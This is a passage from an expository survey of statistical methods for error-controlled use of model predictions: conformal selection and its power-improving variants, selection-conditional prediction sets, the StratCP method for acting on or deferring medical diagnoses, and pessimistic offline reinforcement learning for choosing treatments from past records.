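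Conformal Alignment objects that conformal factuality makes answers vaguer and therefore less useful, but it does not measure how much usefulness is lost. Conformal Alignment itself accepts or withholds a long answer as a whole, so one wrong sentence can cause a page of correct ones to be withheld. It suits work where accepted outputs can be used as they are and an expert can handle the rest. Someone without access to an expert may be better off with a short set of possible answers or a vague answer than with nothing.

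### Certifying more outputs with the same labels

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*, argue that conformal selection loses power because it substitutes the threshold for the unknown outcome, which inflates the p-values. They propose ranking cases by the estimated odds of failing instead of using p-values. This follows the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on the most powerful test between two hypotheses. In one simulation with a 10% limit, their method found 70–74% of the good cases, compared with 40–43% for conformal selection.

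But in that comparison, the winning version used a prediction model that included the true pattern in the data, while conformal selection used a linear regression that didn't. When Qin and colleagues gave their method the same regression, the two methods performed about equally well. Their theorems also limit the FDR only as the calibration set grows without bound, and the winning version slightly exceeded the limit.

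The objection has little force against Conformal Alignment. Its clipped score gives every failing case the same value whether or not the threshold replaces the case's outcome, so the substitution does no harm. Its predictor estimates each output's chance of passing, so the method already ranks outputs by that estimate. The simulations do show how much can be gained from a better predictor, and the number of expert labels limits how good the predictor can be.

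Conformal Alignment has to split those labels, so of 400 labelled scans it might use 250 to train the predictor and 150 for calibration. Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, use all 400 for both. Ordinarily that would break the guarantee, because a predictor scores the cases it was trained on differently from new ones. To avoid this, they add the new drafts to the training data with a placeholder label of "fail", then score each labelled or new scan with a predictor trained on all the others. The placeholder is correct for any draft that does fail, so training treats that draft exactly like a labelled scan and the ranking argument still works. If a draft would pass, its placeholder is wrong, but certifying it can't be an error.

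In the revised version of the paper, Bai and Jin tested the method on X-ray reports, with 400 labelled and 100 new scans. It found clearly more good reports than Conformal Alignment with each of three types of predictor, and the error rate stayed within the limit. The method requires training 500 small predictors for these data, which takes minutes on ordinary processors. Its main weakness is that wrong placeholders dilute the training data, especially when new drafts far outnumber labelled ones. A variant that adds only one new draft at a time reduces this problem but would need about 40,000 predictors.

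A user might also try several predictors and keep the one that certifies the most outputs. This brings back the winner's curse, since that predictor may be the one that was luckiest on the calibration data. In the X-ray test, choosing this way pushed the error rate well above the limit. Bai and Jin instead choose a predictor separately for each new draft, using a rule that makes the same choice if the draft swaps places with any labelled scan. Their method kept the error rate within the limit and found more good reports than setting aside some labels to choose the predictor.

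Users may want a varied list as well as a long one. A chemist gains little from 20 nearly identical compounds. In *Diversifying Conformal Selections*, Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat selection as a process that removes the least promising cases one by one. Of the several stopping points that keep the FDR within the limit, they choose the one expected to give the most varied list. The result is always a subset of the original selection, so making the list more varied can mean losing some good cases.

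*ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the ranking during selection. After each removal, the user may use the labels revealed so far to retrain the predictor or favour different kinds of cases, but can't see the labels of calibration cases that haven't been removed. If radiologists review the rejected drafts during the process, their verdicts can improve the ranking of the remaining ones. This can make the list both longer and more varied than ordinary conformal selection would. However, Bai and Jin found that ACS could be less powerful than their own method at finding as many good cases as possible.

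## What should be done where the evidence is thin?

A hospital that certifies some of its model's X-ray drafts still has to decide what to do with the other drafts. It can send them to a radiologist, who then learns nothing from the model about what the scan might show. In other cases no expert can answer the question, such as when it is which of two treatments works better and the only evidence is past records.

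In Jin's work, if someone else can take over the case, the user defers it and passes on a set of possible answers, with a coverage guarantee that holds specifically for deferred cases. If the user has to choose an action now, she picks the one with the highest cautious estimate.

### Prediction sets for selected cases

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how long patients will stay in intensive care. It has 1,000 past patients with known stays and 200 new ones, and it picks the 20 new patients with the shortest predicted stays for an early-discharge programme. To put a range around each of those 20 predictions, ordinary conformal prediction would use the model's errors on all 1,000 past patients. But the hospital picked these 20 for their low predictions, and some were low because the model underestimated the stay. Most of the past patients would not have been picked this way, so their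 errors are a poor guide to the errors on these 20.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, propose a method called JOMI, which uses only the past patients who would have made it. For each selected new patient, it works as follows:

1. Swap a past patient into the new patient's place, and put the new patient among the calibration cases.
2. Rerun the selection. If it picks the past patient in that place, add him to a "reference set".
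3. Do this for every past patient, then build the conformal prediction set from the errors in the reference set alone.

In the example, a past patient qualifies if his predicted stay is shorter than that of every new patient who was not selected. About one in ten will qualify, so the reference set has about 100 patients. For 95% coverage, the hospital takes the 96th smallest of their 100 errors. If that error is two days, a predicted stay of three days becomes a range of one to five.

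The ranking argument works again because the selection would have picked any member of the reference set in the new patient's place. Knowing that it picked the patient in that place therefore gives no hint about which of them it was. The selection rule can be almost anything, including software that optimises a budget, as long as it ignores the order of the calibration cases. The result is selection-conditional coverage:

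P(Y ∈ C(X) | the case was selected) ≥ 1 − α.

The drawback is a smaller set of comparable cases. If the hospital picked only two of the 200 patients, that set would have about ten cases. A 95% range needs at least 19, so JOMI would return a range with no upper limit. The hospital could still get a 90% range, which needs nine.

Statisticians often use a different measure, the false coverage rate (FCR), which Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced in 2005. It is the expected share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the truth, counted as zero when nothing is selected. Suppose there is one new patient, the hospital selects her 5% of the time, and her prediction set is wrong whenever she is selected. The FCR is 5%, because the other 95% of the time counts as error-free, but the selection-conditional coverage is zero. With a single new case, any ordinary 95% conformal set already keeps the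 FCR within 5%, so a 5% FCR limit adds no protection against the effects of selection.

With larger batches, the FCR can be the stricter measure. Suppose half of all batches have one selected patient, whose set is wrong, and the other half have 19, whose sets are all right. One selected patient in 20 has a wrong set, so coverage given selection is 95%, but the FCR is 50% because it gives every batch the same weight. JOMI can meet both standards if step 2 also requires that the swap not change the number of selected patients, although this may shrink the reference set further.

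Some selection rules, including conformal selection, depend on the calibration outcomes. The swap then puts a case with an unknown outcome among the labelled ones, so JOMI has to consider every value that outcome could take. Conformal selection depends only on whether the outcome meets the criterion, so two reference sets are enough. A chemist can therefore get a list of compounds with an FDR limit and a valid range of binding strengths for each compound on it.

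Jin and Ren tested JOMI on intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database, using 3,000 calibration patients and 2,000 new ones in each of 500 runs. They built ordinary conformal ranges for each patient's length of stay and selected the patients whose range was at most five days wide, as a hospital might if it sent only the uncertain cases to a doctor. For the selected patients, the ordinary ranges could contain the true stay less often than the target rate. JOMI widened them by about the right amount to reach that target. The ordinary ranges also fell short at high coverage targets when Jin and Ren selected patients whose upper limit was below six days.

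Selection can make ordinary sets either too small or larger than necessary. In the HIV screen, one scoring rule made them too small for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and larger than necessary for those with the highest. Another scoring rule did the reverse. With the first rule and a coverage target of 20%, the lowest-ranked compounds got empty sets, which are always wrong. Average coverage still met the target because the sets for other compounds were right often enough. Nobody would use a 20% target in practice, but the same problem occurs at higher targets. The user can't tell in advance whether the sets should be larger or smaller.

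### Acting on some patients and deferring the others

StratCP, the method in Jin's *Act or Defer* paper, combines the two guarantees. For each possible diagnosis, it uses conformal selection to choose which of a foundation model's predictions doctors act on, with an FDR limit such as 5%. The remaining patients are deferred. They are harder than average, so StratCP builds their prediction sets using only the calibration patients whom the same rule would have deferred, as JOMI does for selected cases. Among deferred patients, the set contains the true diagnosis with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When the model predicts survival time, deferred patients get a lower bound on it instead.

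A set that contains two unrelated diseases gives a doctor little idea of what to do next. StratCP can use clinical guidelines to change the order in which diagnoses enter the set, so that neighbouring stages of one disease, or conditions with the same follow-up, tend to appear together. It calibrates the size of the set after this reordering, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

The tests mainly compared StratCP with the shortcut from the HIV screen, which is to act whenever an ordinary conformal set contains a single label. One task was to predict from microscope slides whether a brain tumour had an IDH mutation, a marker that helps determine the type of tumour and the patient's outlook. Doctors normally need a separate laboratory test to detect it. Zitnik Lab reports that, with the error limit set at 5%, 4.6% of StratCP's mutation calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% of the shortcut's.

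On another task, with retinal images and 39 eye conditions, the shortcut was too cautious. It selected 97.5 patients on average, with an error rate of 4.0%, while StratCP selected 119.2, with an error rate of 4.8%. StratCP therefore made roughly 5.7 wrong calls, compared with 3.9 for the shortcut. About 8% of its extra calls were wrong, although its overall error rate stayed within the limit.

The difference was largest in predicting which patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, would live at least 18 months. Of the patients StratCP selected, 95.4% did, compared with 77.7% of those selected using the model's most probable label. Ordinary conformal sets identified only 2.1 such patients on average, against StratCP's 36.6. In a version of the work for models of electronic health records, Zitnik Lab found the largest gains for rarer and more serious conditions, which fits the arithmetic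 of the HIV screen.

In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate that diagnosing a common type of glioblastoma from the slide alone would save about 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650 per patient. They put the saving for the United States at $12.5 million a year, which implies about 7,600 such diagnoses. These figures are projections, and the paper lists trials in working clinics as future work.

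StratCP needs labelled cases from the place where doctors will use it, and images from elsewhere may not be a safe substitute. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) examines a related guarantee, which limits the average share of retinal blood vessels that a model misses. The exchangeability that this guarantee requires did not hold across three public databases with different cameras and populations. A hospital that treats few patients with a rare tumour may need years to collect enough labels of its own.

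### Choosing an action from old records

Deferring a case helps only if someone can resolve it. A doctor who has to choose a treatment today may have no evidence except what happened to earlier patients.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. The program usually learns by trial and error, for example in a game or simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of records, such as hospital files or logs of human driving, and can't try anything new. Its task is to find a good policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

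Estimating the value of each action from the records and choosing the highest can favor a rarely used action whose estimate is too high by chance. Suppose treatment A worked for 60% of 10,000 patients and treatment B worked for three out of four. B has the higher estimate, but a treatment that works half the time has a 31% chance of at least three successes in four. If the records include 20 such treatments, each tried on four patients, at least one is almost certain to look better than A. This is the winner's curse again. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call it spurious correlation, because the same errors that inflate an action's estimate also cause the program to choose it.

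Their remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract a penalty from each estimate, larger when there are fewer data, and then choose the option with the highest result. For a simple success rate, the penalty can come from Hoeffding's inequality: with at least 95% probability, the average of n outcomes between 0 and 1 lies within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true value.

| Treatment | Patients | Observed success rate | Penalty | Cautious estimate |
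|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

The doctor chooses A. B may still be the better treatment, but it would need about 70 patients with the same success rate to overtake A.

This rule limits how much the doctor can lose, provided every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. The chosen treatment is then at least as good as its cautious estimate, which is at least as high as the best treatment's cautious estimate. That estimate is below the best treatment's true value by at most twice that treatment's penalty, so the doctor can lose no more than that. If A is the best treatment, she loses nothing in this case, and the bound, which she can work out in advance, is about 0.03. If B is the best, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

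Treatment often takes several steps, and each choice affects which situations come later. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm that Jin, Yang and Wang propose, handles this by working backwards:

1. At the last step, estimate the reward of each action in each state, such as a patient's condition. Subtract the penalty, choose the action with the highest result, and record that result as the value of the state.
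2. Go back one step. For each action, estimate the immediate reward plus the recorded value of the state it leads to, then subtract the penalty and choose as before.
3. Continue to the first step. The chosen actions form the policy.

The algorithm also keeps each value between zero and the largest reward still possible. Let V\*(x) be the expected total reward of the best policy π\* from a starting state x, and V̂(x) that of the learned policy. If the penalties Γ cover all the estimation errors at once with probability 1 − ξ, then with at least that probability

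V\*(x) − V̂(x) ≤ 2 Σ E[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ],

where the sum runs over the steps h, and s_h and a_h are the states and actions that the best policy would go through. With three steps and a penalty of 0.02 at each, the learned policy loses at most 0.12.

The records therefore need to be good only along the path the best policy would take, though nobody knows that path in advance. Poor data on other treatments do not increase the bound. The learned policy can also do better than the doctors in the records, if those doctors used the best treatments often enough. When there are few enough states and actions to count, the penalty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times an action appears in a given state, so four times the data halves it.

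Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case on problems where rewards and the chances of moving between states are linear functions of known features. For any algorithm, there is such a problem and a dataset on which its expected loss is comparable to the same kind of sum. The gap between this result and their bound depends mainly on the number of features and steps.

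The theorem assumes that the recorded state and action account for the outcome. Hospital records can violate this assumption. If doctors gave a drug mostly to patients who looked healthier in ways nobody wrote down, the drug will seem better than it is. With 10,000 such records, the penalty would be tiny, but the estimate would still be wrong.

### How much the old data must cover

Some problems involve only one decision per person, but the best action depends on the person's features. Researchers often estimate the value of a policy by weighting each past outcome by one over the probability of the action taken. If patients of some kind had a 1% chance of getting a drug, each one who got it counts 100 times. A few unusual patients can then greatly change the estimate.

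To avoid this, earlier methods assumed uniform overlap, meaning that every action had at least some minimum probability of being chosen for every kind of person. This assumption is often unrealistic. Some actions are rare because they are expensive, and a system that learns as it goes will gradually stop trying options that seem bad.

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, drop this assumption. They penalise each policy according to how unstable its weighted estimate is, then choose the policy with the highest result. Only the best policy needs good overlap. If the past system gave that policy's actions a probability of at least C\* for everyone, the loss after T people is at most of order

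√( d / (C\* T) ),

leaving out logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the set of policies under consideration. The earlier bounds had the smallest probability of any action in place of C\*. If the best policy's actions had a probability of at least 20%, and the rarest action 0.1%, the new bound is about 14 times smaller.

Unlike the linear version of pessimistic value iteration, the method also needs no model of how outcomes depend on a person's features. But the user must know how likely the past system was to choose each action. A randomised trial or an online platform can usually supply these probabilities, but a hospital would have to estimate them from its records. Jin and colleagues expect it to be difficult to extend the method to estimated probabilities, because rarely chosen actions leave little data for estimating how rare they were.

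In one of their simulations, the past system chose the best of five actions 90% of the time and the second-best 1% of the time. The greedy method, which picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes missed the best action, even though that action had by far the most data, because the estimate for the second-best was so noisy. Pessimism largely solved this. They also turned 33 public classification datasets into decision problems that rewarded choosing the right class. Pessimism did better than the greedy method on many of them, especially when the system that collected the data could sharply reduce exploration. When it had to keep exploring, the two methods performed about equally well.

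### Is pessimism too cautious?

A doctor who follows the pessimistic rule will keep prescribing A and never find out whether B is better. The rule favours whatever people have done often, so an old practice can survive just because it is well documented. Too large a penalty can also make the results worse, as it could in a simulation with ten actions where the past system alternated between favouring the better half and the worse half. A small penalty in that simulation improved on the greedy method.

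Jin and colleagues have a partial reply to this. Their guarantee compares the learned policy with every policy under consideration:

loss of the learned policy ≤ the minimum over all policies of (that policy's loss + twice its penalty).

If the best policy has little evidence behind it but a well-tested one is only slightly worse, the user loses little by choosing the well-tested one. In another simulation, the past system chose the best of five actions 10% of the time and the second-best 80% of the time. Neither method could reliably find the best action, but the pessimistic one could still find the second-best. To set the size of the penalty, Jin and coauthors suggest cross-validation, in which policies are learned with different penalties on one part of the data and compared on another. This worked well in their simulations, although they have no theory for it when the past system was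 itself learning.

They also proved that no method can have a much better worst-case loss, given how well the data cover the best policy. This is a weaker defence of pessimism, because the greedy method is optimal in the same sense when every action has good overlap. The case for pessimism therefore depends on the data being uneven. A worst-case result also leaves out what the user may know from elsewhere. If laboratory studies gave strong reasons to expect B to work, a doctor who used them could do better on average than one who used only the four patients.

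The objection is strongest when the user can still experiment. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms then add to the estimate the same measure of uncertainty that pessimistic value iteration subtracts, and try the action with the highest total. A's success rate is unlikely to be above 0.61, while B's could be close to 1, so these algorithms would test B next. A hospital could reasonably prescribe A today and include B in its next trial.
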